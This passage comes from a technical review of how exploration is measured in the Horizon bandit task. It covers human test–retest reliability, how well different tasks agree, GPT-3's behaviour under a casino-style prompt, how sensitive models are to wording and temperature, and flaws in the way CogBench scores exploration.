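| Ignores all evidence 10% of the time | Zero | Near zero | Raised | 0.10 |

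The third player could get a high w₃ because total uncertainty and the number of remaining choices both fall during a ten-trial game. Comparing RR with SS games on the same trial would avoid this mistake, but fitting all trials together might not.

Researchers also sometimes use different names for these quantities. Gershman and Tzovaras use "random exploration" only for the effect of total uncertainty. In their data, people with one variant of a gene that affects dopamine chose more randomly overall, but their randomness did not depend more on total uncertainty. These people would probably count as random explorers by the drifting bandit's σ, but they would not by w₃. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, call the variability linked to value difference "undirected" exploration and treat it as a third strategy. Witte and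 colleagues call it "value-guided exploration" and measure it by the weight people give to value, so a higher number means less noise.

Directed exploration has a more consistent meaning across these tasks, which all measure a preference for the option players know less about. But only the Horizon task subtracts the preference players show when the information is useless.

### Do people get the same score twice?

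Witte and colleagues tested 175 people on the Horizon task, a version of Gershman's task, and the drifting bandit, and tested them again on all three tasks six weeks later. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 would mean the differences between people were exactly the same in both sessions.

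| Task | Directed exploration | Weight on value |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon task (change from short to long games) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Gershman's task | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Drifting bandit | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Questionnaires and tests of working memory mostly had reliabilities above 0.75. The rate at which people switched between machines had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, which was higher than that of any fitted score. In the second session of the Horizon task, the horizon no longer had an average effect on the weight people gave to value, but it still affected directed exploration.

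Subtraction is one likely cause of the low reliability. If two measurements vary equally across people, each has reliability r, and their correlation is c, then the reliability of the difference between them is

(r − c)/(1 − c)

With r at 0.7 and c at 0.6, the difference has a reliability of only 0.25. Much of what is stable about a person is present in both short and long games, so the subtraction removes it but keeps the measurement error from both.

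Another possible cause is that Witte and colleagues used a shorter and harder version of the Horizon task. If random error were the only problem, a standard formula for lengthening a test predicts that going from 80 games to 320, the number used in 2014, would raise the reliabilities from 0.30 to 0.63 and from 0.11 to 0.32. But the researchers' simulations suggest that more games would help less than the formula predicts. For simulated players with known parameters, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 to 0.90 with 80 games and at 0.88 to 0.94 with 180 games.

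People themselves may change between sessions. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found poor to moderate reliability for the fitted parameters of two learning tasks, one of them a two-armed bandit. Its simulations showed that the method would have detected good reliability if the participants had been stable, so the study concluded that their learning had really changed. Adding trials to one session would measure a person's behaviour that day more precisely, without making that measurement a better guide to their behaviour a month later.

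Low reliability also weakens the evidence that directed and random exploration are separate. Measurement error shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the score's reliability. In the discounting study by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, impatience correlated −0.30 with directed exploration and 0.04 with random exploration. If impatience were equally related to both strategies, and the scores had the reliabilities that Witte and colleagues found, the expected correlation with random exploration would be −0.18, at the edge of the 95% confidence interval for the observed value. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different versions of the task and different scores, but unequal reliability could account for much of the difference between the two correlations.

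### Do the tasks agree?

In Witte and colleagues' first session, directed exploration scores from Gershman's task and the drifting bandit correlated at 0.39. The Horizon task's directed score correlated with the other two at only 0.12 and 0.17. Correlations between the weights on value were very low, and one was negative (−0.17).

Defenders of these measures can reply that unreliable scores cannot agree closely. The correlation a researcher should expect to observe is

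true correlation · √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Measurement error would reduce even a perfect correlation between directed exploration in Gershman's task and in the drifting bandit to about 0.51, so the observed 0.39 implies a true correlation of about 0.76. For the Horizon task and either of the others, the highest observable correlation is about 0.39, and the observed values imply true correlations of about 0.31 and 0.43. These corrected figures may be too high, because people took all three tasks on the same day, while the reliabilities used in the correction count real changes over six weeks as error. Correcting for measurement error brings Gershman's task and the drifting bandit into good agreement, but the Horizon task still does not agree closely with either.

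Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of tasks in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*. They gave 678 people five tasks (not including the Horizon task) and four questionnaire measures, and retested 254 of them a month later. One task was a multi-armed bandit. In another, the "observe or bet" task, players either watch an outcome without earning anything or bet on an option. In a third, they can sample options as often as they like before choosing.

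The seven scores from these tasks were fairly stable over the month, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.69. But only two correlations between scores from different tasks were statistically significant, at 0.17 and 0.23, and most of the others were significantly below 0.2. Correcting for the scores' imperfect stability would raise the 0.23 only to about 0.4. The researchers could not find a satisfactory statistical model in which a general tendency to explore influenced behaviour across the tasks. An earlier study of 261 people, *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, also found that measures from a fishing game, a bandit task and a task about choosing a job candidate did not agree.

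Disagreement between such different tasks is unsurprising. A better test of whether people use the same strategy across tasks is to fit the same model to tasks that differ only in appearance, as *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* did. People searched for rewards in a spatial grid in one task and among abstract patterns in the other, with the same reward structure and number of choices. According to Anvari and colleagues, the random exploration parameter had a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two tasks, and the directed exploration parameter only 0.18. How much someone seeks information may therefore depend on the setting even when the problem is mathematically the same.

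Neither Anvari and colleagues nor Witte and colleagues found a significant correlation between how people described their own exploration in questionnaires and the main task measures of it. This is also a problem in research on risk-taking, where *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* examined 358 measures and found that behavioural ones were considerably less stable over time than self-reports. People may describe their behaviour inaccurately in questionnaires, or a few minutes with slot machines may be a poor sample of how they explore in ordinary life.

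### Can better models find a trait?

Witte and colleagues tried to improve the scores. In the Horizon task, they dropped the subtraction and used only the long games. In Gershman's task, they removed the term V/TU because it was almost indistinguishable from V in the model. They then looked for latent factors, which are estimates of what the scores from all three tasks have in common. This should remove errors and habits that affect only one task.

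The changes raised the reliability of the weight on value in the Horizon task from 0.11 to 0.61. All three tasks contributed substantially to a common factor, and people's scores on that factor correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions. This is good evidence of lasting differences in how much weight people give to value.

But that may not be a difference in exploration. People with a high weight on value choose the better option more consistently, and in the simulations they earned more points. The factor also had a correlation of 0.37 with working memory. Someone could score low because they explore a lot or because they forget which machine paid well. The Horizon task uses short games to separate these possibilities. The weight on value was reliable when measured in long games alone, but its change between short and long games was not. The lasting difference may therefore be in how consistently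 people follow reward in general, rather than in how much more they explore when they have time to use what they learn.

The changes improved the measurement of directed exploration less. Its reliability in the Horizon task fell from 0.30 to 0.18 when the researchers stopped subtracting the short games, so the subtraction cannot be the main reason it was low. A common factor for directed exploration appeared only in the second session. In the first-session data, the measure of directed exploration depended mainly on the drifting bandit (a loading of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship), less on Gershman's task (0.44) and hardly at all on the Horizon task (0.14). People on average avoided uncertainty in the drifting bandit, so a high score on this factor could mean only that a person avoided uncertainty less than others did.

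The two latent factors correlated at 0.64, but a two-factor model fitted much better than a one-factor model. This supports treating sensitivity to uncertainty and sensitivity to value as distinct, even if neither is a pure measure of exploration.

Calling either Horizon score a trait would require evidence that it is stable over time and predicts exploration in other settings, and there is little such evidence so far. The scores are still useful for comparing conditions, but studying their correlations with personality or symptoms requires more reliable measurements. Witte and colleagues recommend using several tasks for this. If there is time for only one, they recommend the drifting bandit for measuring the weight on value. They suggest that measuring directed exploration may require new tasks, with smaller differences between the options, noisier payoffs and averages that change during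 play, so that people have more to gain from seeking information.

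## GPT-3 and the wording of the task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3 as a participant in a series of psychology experiments, including the first notable use of the Horizon task on a language model. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and it is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The study still matters because later researchers reused its method, and because it did not settle how much the scores depended on the model and how much on the wording of the task.

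Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 twelve well-known puzzles, but the results were hard to interpret because the puzzles were probably in its training text. One puzzle involves choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 chose correctly when the cards were in the usual order but wrongly when the researchers changed the order. The Horizon task avoids part of this problem because a model may have read about the task but cannot have memorised the right choice in a game with newly generated payoffs.

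### The casino prompt

GPT-3 continues a text by giving a probability to each possible next piece. Binz and Schulz therefore turned each game into a short story about a casino with two slot machines, F and J, which pay money each time the model plays. The prompt lists the dollars the model has received "when playing in the past", with one line for each forced trial. It ends with the goal of earning as much as possible within the remaining rounds, a question about which machine the model chooses, and an answer that stops after the word "Machine", so that the next letter is the choice. The number of remaining rounds is the only sign of the horizon. In long games, the researchers added each result to the list and asked again.

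*Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) reprints an example with six rounds left. Machine F has paid 51 dollars once, and machine J has paid 39, 40 and 26. F has the higher average by 16 dollars and has been played less, so a greedy agent and an information seeker would both choose it. As with people, only the pattern of choices across many games can distinguish the two strategies.

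Binz and Schulz used Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, at temperature zero. According to the journal version of their paper (2023), they ran 3,200 games, as many as ten people would play in the 2014 design. The human data came from a 2021 study by Zaller, Zorowitz and Niv.

### What GPT-3 did

GPT-3 had an average regret of 2.72 per choice, compared with 3.24 for people (t(38878) = −5.03, p < 0.001). The difference is statistically significant because there were nearly 39,000 choices, but it is only about 0.06 standard deviations. In short games, GPT-3 and people did equally well (p = 0.97). In long games, GPT-3 did better on the first free choice, but people improved more and finished with slightly, though not significantly, lower regret (p = 0.23).

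Low regret is not evidence of exploration. With the payoffs of the 2014 experiment, a greedy agent, which never explores on purpose, would have an expected regret of about 0.8 points on the first free choice, compared with 7.4 for choosing at random. If Binz and Schulz's payoffs were similar, GPT-3 did better than people but worse than a greedy agent would have.

To look for exploration, Binz and Schulz fitted a regression to the first free choices, which *CogBench* later reused for a benchmark score. In equal games, the probability of choosing machine J is

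P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w₁ΔR + w₂h + w₃ΔR·h + b)])

where ΔR is J's observed average minus F's, and h is 0 in short games and 1 in long ones. In unequal games, P is the probability of choosing the less-known machine, and ΔR is that machine's average minus the other's. If choices follow reward less closely in long games, w₃ is negative, which indicates random exploration. If the less-known machine is more attractive in long games, w₂ in the unequal games is positive, which indicates directed exploration.

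| Games | Effect | Sign expected from an explorer | GPT-3 (± standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Reward difference (w₁) | Positive | 0.18 ± 0.01 | < 0.001 |
| Equal | Reward difference × horizon (w₃) | Negative | −0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Unequal | Horizon (w₂) | Positive | −0.15 ± 0.27 | 0.58 |

GPT-3 responded to reward, but the horizon had no detectable effect on how random its choices were or how often it chose the less-known machine. Binz and Schulz call the effect of reward a rudimentary form of random exploration, which is generous. A positive w₁ shows only that choices followed reward imperfectly, and a careless player with no interest in exploring would produce the same result.

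These coefficients correspond to the bonus and noise of the 2014 model. Decision noise is 1/w₁ in short games and 1/(w₁ + w₃) in long ones, so GPT-3's was about 5.6 points in short games and 6.3 in long ones. The 95% confidence interval for w₃, roughly −0.06 to 0.01, is consistent with noise rising by up to about half, but it excludes a doubling, which would require a w₃ of −0.09. In the human data of Feng and colleagues, noise more than doubled.

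The coefficient for directed exploration is harder to translate, because

w₂ = α₆/σ₆ − α₁/σ₁

where the subscripts are the horizons. A player whose bonus stays at 8 points while the noise rises from 4 to 8 would have a w₂ of −1, as if they had lost interest in information. This is probably a minor problem for GPT-3, whose noise hardly changed in the equal games. If its noise was also about 6 points in the unequal games, the upper end of the confidence interval for w₂ (0.38) corresponds to an increase in the bonus of a little over 2 points. The one-step calculation for an ideal player gave an increase of 3.9. The study therefore had enough data to detect a sensible amount of directed exploration, at least with this prompt.

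GPT-3 also strongly favoured the machine that appeared more often in the list, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suggest that this came partly from its training to predict the next word, through which a model learns that a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. In an unequal game, the list names one machine three times and the other once.

The unequal games cannot test this explanation, because the machine mentioned more often is always the one the model has more evidence about. A model that repeats familiar words would therefore make the same choices as one that avoids uncertainty. Researchers could distinguish the two by summarising each machine in one line, with its average payoff and number of plays, so that both names appeared equally often.

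### What the prompt left out

People in the 2014 experiment knew that each machine's average stays fixed during a game, that the spread of payoffs is always the same, and that one machine is always better. The casino prompt omits these facts and presents the forced trials as past earnings. GPT-3 also received each game separately, so it could not learn the usual range of payoffs as people do over hundreds of games.

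A player who doesn't know that the averages are fixed might reasonably give more weight to recent payoffs. Suppose F pays 54 in the first round and J then pays 70, 52 and 46. J's average is 56, so J looks better than F if the averages are fixed. But if each machine's true average typically moves by 8 points between rounds, the best estimate for J is 50.5, with five eighths of the weight on its latest payoff, a quarter on the one before and an eighth on the first. F is then the better choice, even with only one round left. In a long game, drift would also make new information go out of date, but it would give the player a reason to check a neglected machine again.

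The scatter of payoffs determines how much a player can learn from another play. If the less-known machine's payoffs scattered by 16 points instead of 8, its bonus on the one-step calculation would rise from 3.9 points to about 8. If they scattered by only 2, the player would already know that machine's average quite precisely from a single payoff and would learn more from another play of the better-known machine, so the bonus would be about −1.4 points. A model with no information about the scatter has no good way to choose between these values, because it can't estimate how much a machine varies from one payoff.

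Knowing that one machine is always better makes no difference to an ideal player, but it could matter to a player with even a slight dislike of the unfamiliar. An ideal player can plan as if the machines differ, because if they were identical, every choice would earn the same on average. When the observed averages are tied in a long game, trying the less-known machine adds about 6.7 points to the expected total on the one-step calculation. If the player thought there was an 80% chance that the machines were identical, the expected gain would be only 1.3 points, and a dislike worth 2 points would outweigh it.

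Describing the forced trials as past earnings could bring back the confound they were meant to remove. People see a green square marking the machine they must play, so they know that the number of plays is not evidence of quality. A reader of the casino prompt could reasonably assume that the earlier choices were free. Someone who played J three times and F once presumably had a reason, so the counts would be evidence in J's favour.

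The wording may also affect how a model learns from the payoffs. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, a similar casino game that used the same phrase about past play. They fitted a learning model in which each payoff moves the estimate of a machine's value a fraction of the way toward that payoff. The fraction was 0.87 when a payoff was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. People show a weaker form of this optimism. Claude learned about equally from good and bad surprises on plays that the prompt presented as another agent's.

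Such a learner would tend to overvalue the machine it had seen more often. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 50 for both machines. J pays 62, 46 and 54, and F pays 57. The estimate for J rises to 60.4 after the first payoff and falls only to 58.5 after the other two, while F's rises to 56.1. The learner would choose J, although J's average is 3 points lower. Each extra play gives another chance of a high payoff, which raises the estimate much more than later low payoffs reduce it. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 learned in this way, but it is a possible alternative to the explanation based on repeated words.

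The omissions could explain some of GPT-3's preference for the more-seen machine. They explain the missing horizon effect less well, because under most beliefs about the machines, information is still worth more with six rounds left than with one. The exceptions are beliefs that the machines drift very fast or are almost certainly identical. Even so, people had been told what kind of game they were playing and GPT-3 had not, so the comparison was not a fair test of whether GPT-3 *could* explore. A later study of other bandit tasks, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), tried to avoid this problem by adapting its prompts from the instructions given to human participants.

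### Changing the wording and the temperature

For the journal version, Binz and Schulz repeated the task with twelve prompts, which varied the currency (dollars, euros or coins), the names of the options (F and J or 1 and 2) and the story (a casino or a choice between investment funds). GPT-3 performed above chance with all twelve prompts, and with eleven of them it did better than people. Changing the names from F and J to 1 and 2 lowered its regret significantly (p < 0.001), although the names have nothing to do with the payoffs.

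The horizon did not affect GPT-3's noise with any of the prompts (all p > 0.25). In the investment story with the names F and J, GPT-3 moved further towards the fund it had seen more often, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.010 across the three currencies. Binz and Schulz suggest that the model became more cautious because the stakes in finance are high. Across the twelve prompts, the lack of exploration did not depend on one particular story, but they did not test whether explaining the rules of the machines would have changed it.

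Loya and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They ran the task at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model from the original study, and on two newer OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. In short games, all three models had their lowest regret at temperature 0. In long games, higher temperatures raised regret on the early choices, but regret then fell more steeply.

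They also changed how the model answered. The original prompt made the model name a machine immediately. In a chain-of-thought version, the model wrote out its reasoning first, which lowered regret in the two newer models. The oldest model failed to give a clear choice at the end. In another version, the answer began with the words "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", so the model still had to choose without writing out its reasoning. This raised regret, and with it gpt-3.5-turbo came closest to human performance.

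Two further prompts gave gpt-3.5-turbo hints. The model had lower regret than people when it was given a hint to compare the average payoffs, along with help with the arithmetic. It did worse than random choice when the hint was to choose the machine it had seen less often.

Loya and colleagues concluded from these results that language models show a human-like trade-off between exploration and exploitation after simple changes to the prompt. They based this on a fall in regret during long games, which they took as a sign of exploring early and exploiting later. The 2014 measure, by contrast, uses only the first free choice.

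Regret can fall even if a player never changes strategy. For example, a player's decision noise might always be 5.6 points, whatever the horizon. In equal games with the 2014 payoffs, this player's expected regret would be about 1.4 points on the first free choice, when each average comes from only two payoffs, and would approach 1.0 as the averages became more accurate. The player would appear to move from exploration to exploitation on a plot of regret, but would have a random exploration score of zero.

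Loya and colleagues also compared prompts at the temperature where each model had shown the steepest fall in regret, which makes a human-like slope more likely to appear. Their study shows convincingly that performance depends on the prompt and temperature, but it does not directly overturn the finding that GPT-3's first choices did not depend on the horizon. They describe the original result as coming from a single prompt, which is true of the 2022 version but not of the journal version.

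Evidence from other bandit tasks supports their broader point about wording. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini models on games with three or five arms, where each pull either paid out or did not. One version of the prompt told the models to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success". The other told them to do so by finding out which arm that was. With the first version, models often settled early on a worse arm. The second version lowered regret, and GPT-4 did best.

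That is useful for anyone who wants a model to explore, but the result is harder to interpret as a measure of the model's own tendency, because the new sentence makes learning part of the goal. A person given the same sentence in the Horizon task might also choose the less-known machine more often, perhaps even in short games, where the information is useless.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a game with three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. They named the arms either with random strings or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In some games the words matched the payoffs, while in others they called the best arm "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1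 (always choosing the worst).

| Model | Random strings | Names match payoffs | Names mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which does not use the names, scored 0.15. With random strings as names, two of the models did about as well. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing a bad arm and never identified a better one. Gemini was much less affected in this game, but misleading names raised its regret to 0.56 when the task was to recommend clothes. With only ten runs per condition, small differences could be due to chance, but differences as large as those for Qwen and OLMo are unlikely to be.

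Austin and colleagues also found that models explored more when all the payoffs were negative, even though the differences between the arms were the same. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect of losses on people, but it also appeared in short games, so it was not extra exploration. Austin and colleagues did not compare horizons, so they could not check whether the same was true of the models.

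### What noise means in a language model

At temperature zero, a language model gives its most probable answer, so the same prompt should produce the same choice every time, although small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change it. GPT-3's noise of 5.6 points therefore came from giving different answers to prompts whose games had the same difference in average reward, not from random choices.

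One way to describe this is to say that the model chooses J whenever

ΔR + m > 0

where m is the effect, in points, of everything else in the prompt, such as the order of the payoffs, the particular numbers and the letters that name the machines. The value of m is fixed for any one prompt but varies between prompts, and the regression treats that variation as noise. A fitted noise of 5.6 points means that m typically shifted GPT-3's choice by about as much as a 10-point difference in reward. A simple rule, such as following the latest payoff, could be responsible.

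At higher temperatures, the model also chooses partly at random. If L is the logarithm of J's probability divided by F's at temperature 1, then at temperature T

P(J) = 1 / (1 + exp[−L/T])

when F and J are the only possible answers. The researcher therefore sets part of the noise by choosing T, which has no equivalent in an experiment on people. A comparison of the overall noise in a person and in a model is not very informative for this reason. The change from short to long games is a better comparison, but temperature affects that as well.

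At temperature 1, a hypothetical model gives the better-looking machine a probability of 95% in a short game and 70% in a long one. The table shows how often it would choose that machine at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Short game | Long game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 84% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

This model responds to the horizon exactly as a random explorer should, but the response disappears at temperature zero. It could show up only in games where the model is close to indifferent, so that a small change in the probabilities reverses the choice. GPT-3's probabilities might also have changed with the horizon without changing many of its answers, so the lack of a horizon effect on its noise is weaker evidence than the p-value and confidence interval suggest.

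Researchers can check this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, when the developer makes them available. Binz and Schulz did so when GPT-3 chose between gambles described in words. In one case, it gave the riskier gamble a probability of 20%. They did not report the same analysis for the Horizon task. With a person, a researcher would have to repeat the same choice about 320 times to estimate a probability of 70% to within 5 percentage points, and the person would soon notice the repetition. With a model that answers immediately, one run is enough. If the model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the researcher would have to sample many lines of reasoning.

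Luo and colleagues point out that when Wang and Wilson gave students the same game twice, earlier games and gradual changes in strategy could still affect the second choice. A model that receives each prompt in a fresh session has no memory of earlier games, so any variation in its choices between identical prompts comes from sampling. At temperature zero, essentially all of the variance in the noise repeats when the game is repeated, compared with about 14% for the students.

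Replaying also allows a cleaner test of the horizon's effect. A researcher could take one game, change only the number of remaining rounds from one to six, and measure how the probability that GPT-3 chooses each machine changes. Differences between games could not hide the effect, because the rest of the text would be the same. Repeating this with the machine names swapped and the payoffs reordered would show whether the effect depends on these details, which should not matter.

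The 3,200 games are as much data as ten people would produce, but they all came from the same model with the same settings. The standard errors therefore reflect which games the researchers happened to generate, not differences between individuals. Binz and Schulz ask whether GPT-3 should count as one participant, because it is a single model, or as many, because it learned to imitate text by many people. The answer affects how to interpret noise in the Horizon task. If a change of wording makes the model imitate a different kind of writer, variation between prompts is more like a difference between people than like one person's inconsistency.

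## CogBench and the problem of scoring a model that does not explore

After the GPT-3 study, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) combined the Horizon task and six other psychology experiments into a benchmark for language models. The preprint covers 35 models, and the conference version, published later that year, covers 40. Newer models have since replaced all of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. But researchers still use the benchmark, and its exploration scores are unreliable for any model that almost always picks the better-looking machine.

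### From 100 games to two scores

Coda-Forno and colleagues used the casino prompt from the GPT-3 study. They set the temperature to zero and limited each answer to one token, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Each model played 100 games by default.

They also kept the regression from the GPT-3 study, in which the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) are

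w₁ΔR + w₂h + w₃ΔR·h + b

with h equal to 0 in short games and 1 in long ones. The directed exploration score comes from w₂ in unequal games, and the random exploration score from w₃ in equal games. A third score, for performance, is the average number of dollars the model earned.

The benchmark then puts every result x on a common scale:

score = (x − x_random) / (x_person − x_random)

A random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1. The random agent's choices don't depend on reward or horizon, so its expected coefficients are zero. Each exploration score is therefore roughly the model's coefficient divided by the average person's. People's w₃ is negative, so a model whose w₃ is also negative gets a positive random exploration score.

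A hundred games are too few for precise scores. If half the games are equal and half unequal, each exploration score depends on about 50 choices. The standard errors would be nearly six times as large as in the GPT-3 study, which used 3,200 games, or about 1.5 for w₂ and 0.1 for w₃. A person whose bonus rises from 0 to 8 points and whose noise rises from 4 to 8 has a w₂ of 1 and a w₃ of −0.125, so the typical error is about as large as the effect being measured.

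The scale also does not show how much people differ. According to *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 language models with people on 13 tasks, CogBench uses only the human averages, and only for scaling. If directed exploration scores varied as much as they do in the pooled human data of Luo and colleagues, the standard deviation on this scale would be about 2.4, and roughly a third of people would score below zero. Some of this spread is measurement error, but a model that scores zero for directed exploration would not stand out in a group of human participants.

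### High earnings with little exploration

Coda-Forno and colleagues described seven well-known models in detail, and all of them except Google's text-bison earned more than people in the Horizon task. But they explored little, apart from LLaMA-2-70-chat, whose random exploration score was higher than the average person's. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models did well mainly by exploiting. This fits the GPT-3 result, which came from far more games.

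LLaMA-2-70-chat is a version of LLaMA-2-70 that Meta trained further for conversation. The original model performed about as well but did not show the same random exploration. The extra training may have caused the difference. As with GPT-3, the temperature was zero, so the score reflects differences between prompts rather than chance in the choices. The evidence is also weak, because a model with no horizon effect could get a high score from 50 choices by luck, and LLaMA-2-70-chat was the only exception among seven models.

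### What a greedy agent would score

A greedy agent ignores the horizon, so it is equally likely to choose the less-known machine in long and short games, and it never chooses the machine with the lower average. Both of its exploration scores are therefore zero when measured as the change in these shares between short and long games. A random agent also scores zero on both, and only the performance score distinguishes the two agents.

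The regression does not reliably give the greedy agent a zero, because the agent's choice curve is a step. It jumps from 0% to 100% where the two averages are equal. A logistic curve rises smoothly, and making it steeper always brings it closer to the step. In equal games, the fitted probability of each of the agent's choices is

1 / (1 + exp[−w·|ΔR|])

where w is the slope. Raising w increases this probability for every choice in which the averages differ, so no finite slope fits best. The coefficient w₃ is the slope in long games minus the slope in short ones, and the difference between two infinite slopes has no definite value.

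Statistical software may still return a number, because it stops after a certain number of steps or penalises large coefficients. Suppose it stops once the curve gives every choice a probability of at least 99%. If the smallest lead is 0.5 points in the short games and 2 points in the long games, the slope has to reach 9.2 for the short games but only 2.3 for the long ones. The difference is −6.9, which is 55 times the −0.125 of the person described above. The greedy agent would get a very large random exploration score because of which games it happened to play.

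Real models are seldom perfectly greedy, so their slopes usually have finite estimates. But the closer a model comes to greedy play, the more its score depends on a few trials where the two options look almost equally good.

### Why a greedy agent can earn more than people

Noise in people's choices lowers their scores in this task. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a separate benchmark that also includes the Horizon task, fitted a learning model to the choices of 25 people and had it play games from the original design. The model earned 54.6 points per choice when its choices were as noisy as people's, and 56.0 when it always took the machine it rated higher. The table compares these results with calculated values for other players, treating the noisy version as the average person.

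| Player | Points per choice | Scaled performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 50.0 | 0 |
| Model fitted to people, with noise | 54.6 | 1 |
| Model fitted to people, without noise | 56.0 | 1.3 |
| Greedy agent | about 56.6 | 1.4 |
| Always picks the better machine | 57.4 | 1.6 |

Removing the noise adds 1.4 points per choice, or about 8 points over six choices. Exploring well adds much less. A greedy agent and a player with the ideal bonus of about 4 points choose differently only when the less-known machine is slightly behind. With the 2014 payoffs, this happens in about 7% of long unequal games. By the one-step calculation, exploring in those games adds about 3.7 points to the total on average, or about a quarter of a point averaged over all long unequal games.

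A model can therefore outscore people without exploring at all, by avoiding the errors that lower people's scores. This explains CogBench's main result without assuming any skill at exploration. A high performance score is also poor evidence that a model would explore when it needed to, because the task hardly rewards exploration.

### Better and more human-like are different goals

An ideal player would show directed exploration but no random exploration. A model that moved from greedy play towards ideal play would become more human-like in that it would start to seek information when that was useful. If it also copied people's random exploration, it would become still more human-like but earn less.

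Coda-Forno and colleagues compared models with people across all ten behavioural scores in the benchmark, and found that models trained with human feedback were on average 11.7% closer to people than models without it. Closeness is a reasonable measure for a researcher who wants a model to imitate participants, but for someone who wants good decisions, a random exploration score of 1 is no better than a score of 0, and in the Horizon task it is worse.

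### How a growing bonus can score zero

The directed exploration score has a further problem, which was minor for GPT-3 but can be serious for other players: it depends on noise as well as on the information bonus. This follows from the published formulas, although neither the CogBench paper nor the 2014 paper derives it. In the 2014 model, the log-odds of choosing the less-known machine, leaving out side preference, are (ΔR + α)/σ. Matching this to the regression in short games gives

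w₁ = 1/σ₁ and b = α₁/σ₁

and in long games

w₁ + w₃ = 1/σ₆ and b + w₂ = α₆/σ₆

Subtracting the short-game terms from the long-game terms leaves

w₂ = α₆/σ₆ − α₁/σ₁

w₃ = 1/σ₆ − 1/σ₁

The coefficient w₂ therefore measures the change in the ratio of bonus to noise, whereas the 2014 score measures the change in the bonus itself. If a player's bonus doubles from 4 points in short games to 8 in long games, and the noise also doubles from 4 to 8, then w₂ is 8/8 − 4/4 = 0. The player scores zero for directed exploration despite giving up twice as many points for information in long games.

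The reason is that w₂ measures the effect of the horizon only when the two machines are tied. At a tie, this player chooses the less-known machine 73% of the time in both short and long games. When the less-known machine is 8 points behind, the player chooses it 27% of the time in short games and 50% in long ones. That change appears in w₃, which the benchmark doesn't use to measure directed exploration.

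The invented players below show how much the scores can differ from the changes in points. The first player represents the average person, and each player's noise is the same in equal and unequal games.

| Player | Bonus, short to long | Noise, short to long | Directed score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus and noise both double | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 0 | 1 |
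| Constant dislike of the unknown | −4 to −4 | 4 to 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Near-ideal, with little noise | 0 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly less consistent in long games | 0 to 0 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 4 |

The player with a constant dislike of the unknown gets half the average person's directed score, although the bonus never changes. Extra noise weakens the effect of the dislike in long games, which looks like a growing interest in information. The last player's noise rises by 1 point, compared with 4 for the average person, but the random exploration score is four times as high because a change in noise from 1 point to 2 alters the slope much more than a change from 4 to 8.

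These distortions matter most in comparisons between people and models, because models can be far less noisy. They probably don't overturn CogBench's conclusion that most of the featured models explored little, since low noise would tend to magnify any response to the horizon. But they make a score such as LLaMA-2-70-chat's hard to interpret, because it could come from a large increase in noise or from a small increase in a model that was very consistent in short games.

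Researchers could correct the problem without collecting more data. The change in the bonus, in points, is

α₆ − α₁ = (b + w₂)/(w₁ + w₃) − b/w₁

and the change in noise is 1/(w₁ + w₃) − 1/w₁. For the player whose bonus and noise both double, these formulas give 4 points each. They become unstable for a model that barely responds to reward, because they divide by a slope close to zero.

If a model is perfectly consistent, the slope still has no finite estimate, but the researcher can estimate the bonus directly from the choices. For example, if the model always chooses the less-known machine when that machine is 3 points behind or less, and never when it is 5 or more behind, the bonus must be between 3 and 5 points.

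### Scores for newer models

In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) used CogBench to test three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, each with thinking mode off and on. They also tested their own prompting method, NeuReasoner, in which a model with thinking off analyses the question through a series of specialised prompts before it answers. The temperature was zero, and the Horizon task had about 100 trials.

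| Model | Method | Performance | Directed exploration | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
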